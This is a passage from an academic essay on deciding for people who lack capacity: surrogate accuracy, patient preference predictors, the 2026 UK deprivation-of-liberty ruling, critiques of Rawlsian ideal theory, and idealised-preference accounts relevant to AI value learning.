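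Critics also object that the standard gives little guidance in the hardest cases. An unconscious stranger with no known history has no expressed wishes to interpret, so someone will have to decide for him, whatever the law calls it. In other cases, will and preferences conflict. A woman with severe anorexia may refuse food today although she has long wanted to live and see her children grow up. The psychiatrist George Szmukler treats a person's will as her deep and fairly stable commitments, which should normally prevail over conflicting preferences. This view sensibly favors the woman's long-held wish to live, but it also allows others to overrule what she is saying now, which the committee wanted to prevent.

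A defender can reply that such cases are a small share of the decisions others make for disabled people. Most are about meals, money, company and where to live, and when these decisions go wrong, it is usually because nobody has tried very hard to find out what the person wants. For these decisions, the committee's demand for serious effort before anyone interprets the person's wishes is persuasive, even if its ban on substitute decisions goes too far.

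### What contentment can establish

The UK Supreme Court recently gave more weight to the feelings of people who lack capacity. *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026) concerns adults who cannot decide for themselves where to live and what care to receive, and who live in places that amount, or may amount, to confinement. The European Convention on Human Rights protects people against being deprived of their liberty. In *Cheshire West* (2014), the Supreme Court had held that the key question was whether a person was under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave.

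On 2 June 2026, seven justices unanimously overruled that decision. *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* (Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene, 2026) explains that a person without capacity to decide where to live can now validly consent to what would otherwise be a deprivation of liberty. She must be conscious of her surroundings, have a basic understanding of her living circumstances and show that she accepts them. If she shows that she does not accept them, she will usually be found not to have consented. Silence can count as consent if she understands her situation and has had a realistic opportunity to object.

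The Court reasoned that it would be arbitrary to disregard everyone's expressed feelings because some people cannot express any. Vernon, in *Giving a voice to the vulnerable*, stresses that the case was never about removing safeguards against abuse. The majority in 2014 had wanted to ensure that vulnerable people got regular reviews of their placement and an independent person to pursue their interests, but the justices in 2026 did not think this was a good reason to stretch the definition of deprivation of liberty. Kelly and colleagues report that three charities (Mind, Mencap and the National Autistic Society) had argued that people who lack capacity to agree to their particular care arrangements may be unable to give valid consent to them.

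The test requires a realistic opportunity to object. A value-learning system would need to know whether a resident had one, because her acceptance is evidence of what she wants only if she could have objected. The Court also took into account that sedatives can suppress objections. The test offers less protection to a resident who stopped wanting to go into town because nobody took her, since she could object but sincerely has no objection.

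The safeguards also exclude people who are too disabled to conceive of leaving, because on the Court's reasoning nobody is preventing them from doing anything. They therefore mainly protect people who can make their unhappiness known. A monitoring system designed on the same principle would check least often on the residents whose carers have the most power to speak for them.

### How well surrogates predict

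Substituted judgement assumes that relatives know what a patient would choose. Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of this assumption in 2006. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains that patients in these studies said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations, mostly life-threatening ones, and their surrogates independently guessed the answers. Researchers have to use hypothetical situations because a patient who has lost capacity can no longer confirm a surrogate's guess.

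*Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports that surrogates were right 68% of the time across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs. They did better on scenarios about the patient's current health (79%) than on those about dementia (58%), when patients are more likely to need a surrogate. A coin toss would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review of studies about cognitive impairment, found a median agreement of 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%.

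A high rate of agreement can also be weak evidence that surrogates know what patients want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about treatment for a stroke, and surrogates agreed with patients 76.5% of the time overall. On whether to take a clot-dissolving drug, they agreed 96% of the time. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so a surrogate who always said yes would have been right slightly more often. Only five patients did not want it, and surrogates identified one of them. The study therefore also used kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa for this question was 0.18. A system that serves dependent people needs to recognise the people whose wishes are unusual, because everyone else would get the right treatment by default.

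The evidence is mixed on whether talking beforehand helps surrogates judge a person's wishes. *I Wish I Knew*, which studied what older adults know of their partners' wishes, cites research in which earlier conversations did not significantly improve surrogates' accuracy. The dementia review includes a small 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed treatment beforehand were considerably more accurate, and another in which listening to the patient discuss her values with a researcher helped surrogates. Perhaps the content of the conversation matters more than whether one took place.

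Surrogates may also not be trying to make the choice the patient would make. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study, mainly of white, educated American women, in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. A daughter who agrees to an operation her mother would have refused may have correctly predicted the refusal and chosen the operation anyway. If an accuracy score counts her decision as a wrong prediction, it understates how well she knows her mother's wishes.

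*Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* combined four studies and estimated that 54% of patients preferred to have their surrogates decide. The interval runs from 17% to 90%, because one study found 2% and the others all found more than 57%, so we can't tell whether most patients want this. But for any patient who does, even a perfect prediction of her treatment choice would leave out her wish to have her surrogate decide.

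### Predicting a patient's wishes from data

If relatives are right only about two-thirds of the time, a statistical model might match them. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea of a patient preference predictor to 2007 and credits Annette Rid and David Wendler with the formal proposal in 2014. They suggested surveying many people about their circumstances, their values and the treatment they would want in various situations, then using a model to find which characteristics go with which choices. Doctors could enter details such as an unconscious patient's age, religion and marital status, and get the probability that she would want a treatment such as a ventilator.

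In value learning terms, this is a prior with no evidence from the person herself. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* describes the common objection that a medical decision should reflect the patient's own values rather than correlations with race, age or income. An eighty-year-old widow might refuse a ventilator, but she could fairly resent a doctor who withheld it because other widows her age usually refuse one.

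In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed a version called the P4 that addresses this objection. It would be a language model fine-tuned on material by or about the individual patient, so that its prediction reflects what she has said and valued. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), a reply to their critics, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues say that they have not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype.

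Others have tested parts of the idea. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, a second used information likely to be in health records, and a third added more detail about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the people's own partners, with the best reaching 70.6%. Two of the researchers, Starke and Jox, had earlier criticised the P4. The result is promising, but it covers only one decision. As the stroke study shows, accuracy also has to be compared with how common each answer is.

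Language models have reached a similar figure on easier material. Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, reports that GPT-4 predicted choices between treatments with 70.5% accuracy after seeing examples of a patient's other choices. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five examples to 64% with ten and then levelled off. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, which appears to describe the same project, used 50 synthetic patients derived from real choices about cancer care. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, add that earlier results of about 70% came from data in which people's preferences were much alike, and that it was unclear whether models could predict the choices of individuals who differ, which is what a personalised predictor would most need to do.

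Earp and colleagues are more optimistic. They cite a study in which a language model personalised with interviews predicted a wide range of people's attitudes and preferences with about 85% accuracy, close to how consistently people repeat their own answers two weeks later. They expect this ability to carry over to medicine, given suitable research. But a person's answers about her attitudes don't describe what she would want after a severe stroke, which she may never have considered.

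A predictor could be useful without being more accurate than a relative. Suppose a daughter is right 68% of the time and a predictor 70.6%, on a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally likely beforehand. If their errors are independent, they will agree in 57% of cases and be right in 84% of those. In the other 43%, the predictor will be right only 53% of the time, so its disagreement is a reason to investigate further rather than to overrule her. Both are likely to miss the same unusual patients, so their errors are probably not independent, which would make agreement weaker evidence than these figures suggest.

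### Objections to the personalised predictor

Some critics think that accurately predicting a patient's choice does not in itself respect her autonomy. Starke and Jox argued that respecting it means understanding and applying her own reasons, which requires experience of her as a person. On this view, a machine's correct guess respects her no more than a lucky coin toss. Earp and colleagues reply that it is unclear what kind of understanding is needed, and that people do not always form preferences by reasoning. This reply is somewhat persuasive, since few would object to a stranger reading out the patient's own letter. But a letter contains her reasons, so others can check whether they fit the case, which they cannot do when given only a probability.

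A language model might also produce convincing reasons that were never hers. Because it has learned mostly from other people's writing, it could give the most common view in her turns of phrase. Her family would probably find this more persuasive than a percentage, although it would be no better as evidence. If her son chooses which messages to upload for training, the model's prediction may also reflect his picture of her, while seeming more independent than his own testimony.

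Nobody can fully test a prediction about a particular incapacitated patient. Earp and colleagues explain that if doctors withhold treatment and she dies, she cannot say whether they were right, and if she recovers, the illness may have changed what she wants. Healthy people's views also shift. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably. Relatives' predictions have the same problems, so Earp and colleagues recommend testing predictors and relatives on the same hypothetical scenarios. This is a fair way to choose between them, but it cannot show that either would be right about the real event.

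The strongest practical worry is how people would use the prediction. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that if the P4 performed well, relatives and doctors might feel morally or legally obliged to follow it, even when they believed something else was better for the patient. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a predictor, while the other five would not use one because they decided according to the patient's best interests. Surrogates shared the concern about being bound by predictions and wanted to keep the decision in their own hands. They also feared that hospitals might use predictions to deny expensive care and that predictions might be biased against minority groups.

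These answers raise the earlier problem with carers again. If someone who speaks for the patient is allowed to ignore the prediction, she can put her own interests first, but if she must follow it, she cannot protect the patient from a bad one. A hospital that saves money when patients refuse treatment also has a conflict of interest, so it should not be the only one controlling the predictor.

Earp and colleagues report a suggestion by two commentators, Ballantyne and Style, that avoids some of this. A predictor could draft an advance directive while the person still has capacity and can correct it. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) tested a related prototype, an AI agent that 15 people trained to make medical decisions for them. Over five scenarios, nine of them revised at least one preference. Their preferences about lifestyle stayed stable, while their goals for care and their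 views on pain and cost changed more. One participant changed the settings within four scenarios, after deciding that resuscitation would be a "burdensome life-prolonging measure", so a system that had recorded only their first answers would have learned a preference they no longer held.

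## Whether ethics may assume fully capable persons

A surrogate who asks what a patient would decide if she had capacity is comparing her to someone who can choose. Moral and political philosophers often start from capable people too. They imagine people who reason well, support themselves and deal with each other as equals, then work out what these people owe one another. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a harmless simplification or a mistake about whom morality is for.

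### Abstraction and idealisation

In the 1987 essay *Abstraction, Idealization and Ideology in Ethics*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguished abstraction from idealisation. Abstraction, which every theory involves, leaves out a feature of people without denying it, while idealisation ascribes to people capacities they do not have. A bus company that charges everyone the same fare abstracts from its passengers' health, and the rule applies equally to the ill and the well. If the company writes its timetable as though everyone boards in five seconds, it idealises its passengers, because a man with a walking frame takes longer.

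O'Neill thought that assuming idealised persons was especially dangerous in practical reasoning. When a description of the planets doesn't match what astronomers see, they change the description. But practical reasoning aims to make the world fit its conclusions, so people who don't match the theory "may be blamed for the misfit", as O'Neill puts it in a passage quoted in *Ideal Theory Bioethics and the Exclusion of People with Severe Cognitive Disabilities* (Kittay, 2012).

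Charles Mills (2005), in *“Ideal Theory” as Ideology*, turned this worry into a political charge. He objected to theories that rely on idealisation and push the actual world to the margins. Brännmark (2025), in *Ideal Theory in Social Ontology as Ideology*, lists the marks by which Mills recognised such theories. They include "completely unrealistic capacities", silence about past and present oppression, and little sense of how real institutions put some groups at a disadvantage. Where capacities are concerned, the argument runs roughly as follows:

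1. The theory ascribes to everyone capacities that some people lack.
2. In the society it describes, nobody has the needs that come from lacking them, so its principles make no provision for those needs.
3. People use these principles to judge real institutions, and treat anyone the principles fail as an exception to deal with later.
4. People who have the capacities lose nothing by this, and they do most of the theorising, so few theorists notice.
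5. The theory therefore helps to hide the people it fails, whatever its author intended.

Mills wrote mainly about race, gender and class. Kittay extends the charge to disability, and in particular criticises bioethicists who test intuitions on invented cases, rely on stereotypes of disabled people and rarely examine how their idealisations affect the result. The argument's first two premises are hard to dispute once someone names a capacity and a person who lacks it. The third is a claim about how people use theories, and defenders of ideal theory direct much of their argument against it.

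### What Rawls assumed and what he postponed

Critics of the assumption that persons are fully capable usually target John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class or natural abilities. He argued that they would choose equal basic liberties, and would allow differences in wealth only if everyone had fair opportunities and the worst-off gained as much as possible.

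People choosing without knowing their own abilities would presumably insure themselves against severe disability. Rawls ruled this out by stipulating that the choosers represent only "fully cooperating members of society over a complete life". He assumed that everyone's physical needs and mental capacities are within the normal range. This allowed for ordinary illness and injury but set aside people too seriously disabled ever to contribute in the normal way. *Citizenship, Ability, and Contribution* (2023) points out that by contributing he meant paid work or reproductive labour.

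Rawls postponed the question of what society owes to people who will never cooperate in his sense, because he saw society as a system of cooperation in which everyone who does their part benefits. The first problem of justice was then to find fair terms among people who take part, and a theory that solved it might extend to harder cases. He acknowledged that the extension might fail, and said we would then have to ask whether to reject the theory. Baccarini and Šušnjar, in *Democracy, Ageing, Disability*, cite a less comfortable reason from a 1975 article, in which Rawls set aside disabled people for the moment because their situation arouses pity and anxiety.

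The assumption also affects people who do cooperate. Suppose two women each earn £25,000, and one of them pays £10,000 for help with washing and dressing. Rawls identifies the worst-off largely by income and wealth, so by his measure the two women are equally well off. People behind the veil of ignorance who knew they might need such help would surely ask for a different measure.

### Dependents and the people who look after them

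The philosopher Eva Kittay's daughter, Sesha, has a severe cognitive disability and cerebral palsy. She cannot speak, walk unaided or look after herself, and she loves music, water and company. In *Equality, Dignity and Disability*, Kittay describes how the director of Sesha's residence once saw a carer wheeling Sesha from the bathroom, wrapped in a towel, past the visitors' area. The director called this an offence to Sesha's dignity and had a more private room prepared.

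Kittay agreed with the decision but found it hard to justify. Philosophers have based human dignity on the ability to shape one's own life, to act morally or to cooperate on fair terms, and Sesha may have none of these abilities. Nobody knows whether Sesha minded. The director may have been picturing how a woman without disabilities would feel in that corridor, but such a woman might not have minded. Kittay concludes that people's equal worth cannot depend on what they can do.

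She objects to Rawls that as long as justice holds only between people who can reciprocate, dependents will remain marginal to it. So will the people who look after them, mostly women, whom she calls dependency workers. A mother who cares for a disabled adult all day has to put that person's needs before her own, and often relies on a partner or the state for her income. She is as capable as anyone of cooperating, but she can't compete on equal terms with people who have no such duties. Rawls did count raising children as a contribution, but the question of who looks after lifelong dependents, and what those carers give up, doesn't arise in a theory that assumes a society without such dependents. This part of the objection is the hardest to dismiss on the grounds that such cases are rare.

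According to Stark's *Respecting Human Dignity* (2009), Martha Nussbaum thinks several features of Rawls's social contract exclude people with cognitive impairments. Rawls borrows David Hume's account of the circumstances in which justice arises, which include a rough equality of power. He also treats justice as a matter of mutual advantage, assumes full cooperation, and describes citizens as free, equal and independent. Relaxing one of these assumptions leaves the others in place. Nussbaum also objects that the contract tradition confuses the question of who chooses the principles with the question of whom they are for.

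In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), Alasdair MacIntyre argued that even able reasoners depend on others. Children learn to reason because other people feed them, protect them and teach them to question what they want at the moment. Adults still need friends and colleagues to point out their mistakes. On this view, a theory that starts with independent reasoners leaves out the dependence through which people become rational agents and remain so. MacIntyre concluded that people should give care according to need, without expecting a return from the person they help.

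MacIntyre's argument explains very well why a healthy adult has debts to others and why children have claims, but it explains less well why Sesha, Eva Kittay's severely cognitively disabled daughter, has a claim, since she may never reason in the way the argument describes. MacIntyre answered that any of us could have been in her place. That is true, but Rawls could say the same if he dropped his assumption that everyone is a fully cooperating member of society.

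### Choosing the principles and benefiting from them

Defenders of the contract can accept Nussbaum's distinction between the people who choose principles of justice and the people those principles are for, and use it to defend their own view. Baccarini and Šušnjar argue that the people who choose the principles need not be the only ones who benefit, just as a children's hospital can exist for children while only adults sit on its board. Rights are not self-evident, so somebody has to reason about what they are. Baccarini and Šušnjar think it is fairer to imagine what all reasonable people could justify to each other than to rely on one philosopher's view of human dignity, which others may reasonably reject.

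Stark gives a further reason for keeping the contract. Someone who can act for reasons suffers a particular harm when the state forces her to act against them. If the law taxes a shopkeeper to pay for residential care, she should get a justification that she has reason to accept. Nussbaum bases human dignity partly on this ability to reason, so she cannot easily dismiss the demand. She tries to meet it by showing that people with different outlooks could all support her list of capabilities, but Stark doubts that this can adequately replace agreement on the principles themselves. If Stark is right, critics who abandon the contract to include Sesha must still justify the tax to the shopkeeper.

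A hospital board whose charter names children has a reason to consider their interests. Rawls's choosers look after only the people they represent, and he tells them that all of those people cooperate fully. His theory therefore needs some other way to include people who cannot cooperate fully, and philosophers have proposed several.

Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers argue that people who keep their commitments to someone who can neither reward nor punish them show that they are trustworthy, and that cooperation depends on trust. Christie Hartley widens the idea of contribution to include the ability to recognise and communicate with other people, because relationships of mutual respect begin with that ability. Sophia Wong argues that people with cognitive disabilities may develop the capacities of a citizen under the right conditions, and that society therefore owes them those conditions.

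Others don't base what a person is owed on what she contributes. Samuel Freeman argues that nobody chooses whether to belong to some society, so whether others benefit from cooperating with a person is irrelevant to what they owe her. Stark has proposed keeping Rawls's assumption for the first principles and dropping it when the choosers later decide the minimum everyone should get. In her view, having needs is itself a reason to get a share of what society produces.

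### Which replies leave a derivative status

A person's status is derivative if others owe her something only because of someone else's interests, feelings or abilities. Beaudry's *Disability and Contractual Expectations* applies this test to attempts to include people with severe intellectual disabilities. The table applies it to the replies above, and also to the view that disabled people have claims because those who love them ask for their protection.

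| Reply | Why society owes her something | Is her status derivative? |
|---|---|---|
| Francis and Silvers | Keeping commitments to her builds trust among others | Yes, and it would lapse if trust could come from another source |
| Those who love her | They want society to protect her | Yes, and it depends on having such people |
| Hartley | She can recognise and respond to others | No, but anyone who cannot do so is left out |
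| Wong | She could develop a citizen's capacities | No, but anyone without the potential is left out |
| Freeman | She is a member of society | No, but the contract doesn't explain why membership counts |
| Stark | She has needs | No, but the contract permits this reason and doesn't supply it |

Beaudry is persuasive about the first two replies. The trust that keeps strangers cooperating may be only confidence that others will behave predictably, which a society could build without treating disabled people well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* describes similar proposals in which a human being has full moral status only by "courtesy" or by "proxy". An orphan with nobody to speak for her would do badly under any scheme that relied on relatives.

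His objection to Stark is weaker. He says that her conclusions come from concern for disabled people, which the contract merely accommodates. One could say the same of Freeman's appeal to membership. But Rawls always meant the contract to fit moral convictions. He designed the veil of ignorance to express the conviction that class and talent should not decide what people get, and he was willing to revise the contract if it produced principles that people could not accept on reflection. The conviction that society owes justice to Sesha can shape the contract in the same way. Stark and Freeman have more difficulty explaining how much care she should get when it competes with schools or pensions, because the ideas of need and membership don't determine the amount. Critics of the contract have to answer that question too.

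*Citizenship, Ability, and Contribution* warns against dropping contribution altogether. If a society excuses disabled people from contributing, it may stop creating opportunities for them to do so. The paper draws on a study by one of its authors, Klausen, who interviewed eleven facilitators in Ontario in 2016. Facilitators help adults with significant cognitive disabilities work out what they want and pursue it. Those interviewed reported that these adults wanted relationships in which they gave as well as received. On this basis, the paper defines a contribution as something a person chooses to do because she knows that someone else values it.

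The evidence is weak because the clients had chosen this kind of help, and the facilitators already believed in full citizenship and so had a view of what their clients ought to want. To account for people who do not meet its definition, the paper recommends always presuming that a person can contribute with the right support, and adds a separate duty to meet everyone's basic needs unconditionally. That is sensible, but it means that even a defence of contribution relies on a kind of justice that doesn't require contribution.

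Beaudry would keep the contract for relations between people who bargain or justify themselves to each other, and add other principles for relations of care and trust. Rawls similarly said that political justice needs other virtues to complement it. The danger is that Sesha's care would then be a matter of kindness, so nobody would wrong her by withholding it. Beaudry wants duties of care to be as binding as contractual ones, but admits he would still need a way to decide between them when they conflict.

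### Whether idealisation is the fault

Brännmark offers a different defence, which questions the distinction between abstraction and idealisation. Brännmark points out that leaving things out can distort as much as putting false things in. If a theory of decision-making simply omits biases, readers will picture people who have none. A false assumption can at least be nearly true, so one can ask how far reality departs from it. From the opposite side, Kong (2017), in *“Non-Idealizing Abstraction” as Ideology*, doubts that Mills's preferred kind of abstraction helps, because it takes too little account of how power affects people's judgements about what matters. Even the flat bus fare can also distort, since it leaves out the fact that some passengers can't walk and have no cheaper way to travel.

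Leif Hancox-Li illustrates the problem with a model by Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, in which imaginary people repeatedly divide the rewards of joint work and learn from past results. When one group is a minority, the majority come to demand more from them, and members of the minority come to prefer working with each other or alone. This resembles a pattern among women in several academic fields. However, the model leaves out what real women learn about gender at home and at school. Hancox-Li finds it unclear whether the model just omits this learning or falsely represents it as absent. If every omission of a real cause counts as a falsehood, all models in social science are idealised.

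Táíwò's unpublished draft *Uncommon Features* (2022) builds on this example. He argues that the fault lies in what people infer about the world from a model. Which inferences are safe depends on the model's purpose, and he distinguishes four: describing something accurately, predicting it, guiding action, and understanding what to aim for. Only accurate description requires the parts of the model to match the parts of the world. Physicists can predict how water flows by imagining particles that hop around a grid of hexagons, even though real water has no such grid.

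Táíwò also denies that ideal theory naturally serves the powerful. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu described an ideal democracy by consensus, based largely on Ashanti traditions, to help African societies replace the systems that colonial rule had left behind. Wiredu simplified because he wanted to guide a whole continent, which an account tied to one country's history could not have done.

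This is a good defence of idealising, but it doesn't justify every use of Rawls. Anyone who derives principles for a society without lifelong dependents and then uses them to divide a real budget is inferring from a model to the world. The false assumption matters to that inference because the people it omits are among those who need the money. Mills would blame the theory and Táíwò the person applying it, but both could agree that the principles need further argument before they govern Sesha's care. This criticism applies less to Rawls, who said that the argument was still missing, than to anyone who treats his theory as complete.

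### How far the argument carries over to value learning

The Boltzmann-rational model also contains an idealised person, who could have taken every option the system counts and errs only at random. But unlike Rawls's theory, a reward model, meaning a system's account of what someone values, is supposed to describe an actual person, so people can check it against her. If a robot is designed on the assumption that a woman can carry a cup of coffee without tilting it, a therapist can measure whether she can and a designer can correct the choice set, whereas no measurement could show whether justice includes Sesha. To that extent O'Neill's fear is less serious here, because engineers expect to change a model that doesn't fit.

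Táíwò's defence works less well for value learning than for political philosophy. A system that serves someone starts with a model of how she chooses, then treats one part of that model, the reward function, as a fact about her. Táíwò warns against this inference when a model is useful mainly for prediction.

A false assumption about a person can also be hard to notice. The bus company learns that its timetable is wrong because its buses are late, but a value learner can keep its false assumption and change its estimate of what the person wants instead. When the woman spills the coffee, the robot concludes that she wanted to spill it, and its model then fits her behaviour well. This is O'Neill's misfit, except that the robot attributes it to the woman's values. Correcting the error takes evidence from outside the model, such as a measurement of her strength or her answer when asked what she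 meant.

Even then, some assumptions cannot be tested, such as the normative ones that Armstrong and Mindermann showed no observation of behaviour can supply. Testing the others helps only if the participants include dependent or impaired people. Most of the studies of assistive robots described earlier recruited students or other healthy volunteers, whom the usual assumptions fit better. Mills's claim that theorists tend to overlook what doesn't affect them therefore has some force as a criticism of how researchers choose participants, whether or not it is a fair criticism of Rawls.

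The question of whose claims count returns when a system affects more than one person. Take the father who values staying up until eleven by one unit, and the daughter who values his going to bed at nine by two. If she is the principal, his evening matters to the robot only through her. Let *w* be the weight she gives to his good compared with her own. The value of the late bedtime, as the robot calculates it, is then

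$$w \times 1 - 2$$

so he stays up only if *w* is greater than 2, which means that she cares more than twice as much about his good as about her own. If they quarrel and *w* drops to zero, his wishes stop counting, although nothing about him has changed. This is a derivative status in exactly Beaudry's sense. The robot may know both people's preferences perfectly, so better inference would not help.

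A designer could give the father his own weight. With equal weights the total is still −1, so he goes to bed at nine. Another rule would let him decide his own bedtime, however much it inconveniences her. Choosing between these rules is a question of justice within a household, and the designer answers it even if nobody raises it. The contract theorists' reply also applies here. A system can serve people other than those who instruct or rate it, just as the hospital's board can serve children, but only if somebody specifies that it should, as the hospital's charter must do for children.

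### A critique of preference-based alignment

Critics inside AI research have begun to make arguments like those of O'Neill and Mills. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI systems with human values. The team started from four influential papers on learning from human feedback, collected 576 later papers that cite them, and kept those that dealt substantively with values. Two team members read each paper and answered a fixed set of questions about it.

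One review found that 79% of the papers it examined neither defined nor described values, and that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. It also found that 87% relied on maximising a utility function and 91% did not say whose values they meant. The review concludes that the field took its idea of human beings from economics, where an idealised agent consistently pursues stable preferences, and that researchers now mistake this idea for real people.

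Some of these figures are more reliable than others. Readers agreed about 85% of the time on whether a paper treated values as preferences and 84% of the time on whether it maximised utility. They agreed only 51% of the time on whether a paper treated values as fixed or changing, so the finding that 53% treated them as fixed is unreliable. The sample also stops in 2024, and it started from papers about human feedback, so it was rather likely to show a reliance on preferences.

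The review does not discuss dependence, disability or care. Its examples of what the idealised agent leaves out are culture, social class and life outside market economies. Smart and colleagues recommend that researchers draw on anthropology to study values as people hold them in particular communities. This might improve a system's understanding of what a shared meal means to a family, but a robot would not learn from it that the grandmother cannot lift her spoon. If the researchers asked only those who could answer easily, her relatives would describe the family's values on her behalf.

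## Idealised preferences as a standard of what is good for someone

A person's preferences can be a poor guide to what is good for her if she is ill, misinformed or used to having few options. The usual solution is to say that a system should serve her idealised preferences, meaning what she would want if she were better informed and more rational. Philosophers worked on this idea for more than a century before AI researchers took it up, and many of the philosophers' objections matter most for people who could never become that informed and rational.

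### From desires to an ideal adviser

On the simplest theory of this kind, something is good for a person if they want it. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the counterexample of someone who wants a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects. One possible revision is that something is good for a person if they would want it once they had the facts. But they might not understand the facts, might not know what the alternatives would be like to live through, or might reason badly. So philosophers also imagined the person with greater intelligence, experience of every life open to them, and perfect reasoning from ends to means.

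A person's idealised self may want things that are of no use to the actual person. In Shemmer's example, an uneducated labourer's ideal self has learned to enjoy proving theorems, but his desire for hard problems has little to do with what would make the labourer's life go well. The ideal self may also lack ordinary needs. A man who wants to see a film has reason to look up when it starts, but his fully informed self already knows the start time.

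In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton avoided both problems by making the ideal self an adviser. In his account, a person's good is "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue", if he considered his present situation with full and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, and made no mistakes in reasoning or choosing means. The labourer's ideal self can therefore recommend an evening of football to the labourer, even if that ideal self loves theorems. Rosati (1995) named such theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts.

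Railton had forerunners. In 1874 Henry Sidgwick considered the idea that what is good is what someone would desire if he had a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting it would be like. According to a discussion on the philosophy review site BEARS, Sidgwick did not adopt this theory, perhaps because even a fully informed person might be too weak-willed to want what is best. In 1979 Richard Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts.

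All these theories are subjective, because they hold that a person's own attitudes, suitably improved, are what make something good for her.

### Extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, adapted the idea in 2004. In his proposal, called coherent extrapolated volition, a very capable AI system would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought better, then act on the wishes that fit together.

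For example, a woman might be about to drink bleach that she believes is water. An accurate model of her predicts that she will drink it. The system could separate her beliefs from her values, replace the beliefs with its own more accurate ones and run the model again. The model would then predict that she will ask for water. The system could also simulate what she would want if she deliberated for longer or learned more about herself.

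The first step could help the depressed woman who stays at home because she underestimates how often her outings go well. If the system replaced her estimate with the true odds, its model would predict that she would choose to go out, so the system would offer her an outing. But this assumes that her mistake is in her beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that accurate beliefs combined with a dislike of going out would explain her behaviour equally well. Under that explanation, the same procedure would leave her at home.

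Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* illustrates the difficulty with a robot whose goal is written in a slot in its program. Someone could make the robot cleverer without changing its goal, but nobody would need to do this to learn the goal, because they could read the slot. People's beliefs, habits and values are mixed together, so an idealisation has to construct their values as well as uncover them.

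### Whether there could be such an adviser

*Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994) raises four objections to ideal-adviser theories such as Railton's. The objections are also a problem for Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, although that proposal has a lower standard to meet. Railton's theory is an account of what a person's good consists in, so it has to be right in every case, while Yudkowsky's proposal is a way of finding out what that good is and can tolerate some mistakes.

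Sobel's first objection is that idealisation produces too many voices. A woman's outlook at 20 differs from her outlook at 70, so idealising each would produce advisers who disagree. Favouring one age seems arbitrary, and combining their advice requires some way to weigh one adviser against another. One answer, inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is to simulate many versions of her, developed from different ages and along different paths, and have them vote and bargain in a kind of parliament. The outcome then depends on which versions are included. If most of the lives she could lead would drive her mad, most members of a randomly chosen parliament would be mad.

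Two more objections concern experience. Sobel argues that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one can prevent a person from experiencing another as they otherwise would. He later gave the example of a first kiss, which nobody can experience as a novice would after many other kisses. The adviser would therefore have to live each life, forget it before living the next, and finally recover all the memories. Sobel doubts that remembering a life from this new perspective would reveal what it was like to live it, and he thinks the process might drive the adviser insane.

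The parliament avoids the amnesia because each member lives only one life, but then no member knows enough to compare all the lives. *Against utilitarianism*, a survey of the debate, suggests dropping the requirement that the adviser never err, because any ethical system would sometimes fail to meet it. It also reports Anton Tupa's reply that one can judge a life without adopting the viewpoint of the person living it. Heroin addiction is an example that supports Tupa. An addict may rate the drug above everything else, but few people would want their adviser to adopt that rating merely because it came from experience. These replies are good enough for a system that has to choose between a care home and a flat for someone.

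Loeb (1995) explains that the theory is still attractive because a person's good should have some connection with what moves her, and her informed motives seem better than her uninformed ones. But he largely agrees with Sobel, and according to *Against utilitarianism* he adds that learning enough could take lifetimes and that each new fact might change the verdict. Limiting the facts to the science of the person's own day would implausibly make her good depend on when she lived.

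Sobel's fourth objection is that an adviser who has become used to perfection might think the actual person would be better off dead. Most people would dread severe brain damage for similar reasons. The adviser's judgement would then reflect how much it would lose by living that life, rather than how good or bad the life is for the person living it.

### Whether she has reason to listen

Even a perfect adviser might have no authority over the person it advises. Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's article, illustrates this with someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser has to feel the friends' discomfort to understand it. If she lacks that empathy, the adviser's wishes may not matter to her, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie merely because an imaginary self craves it.

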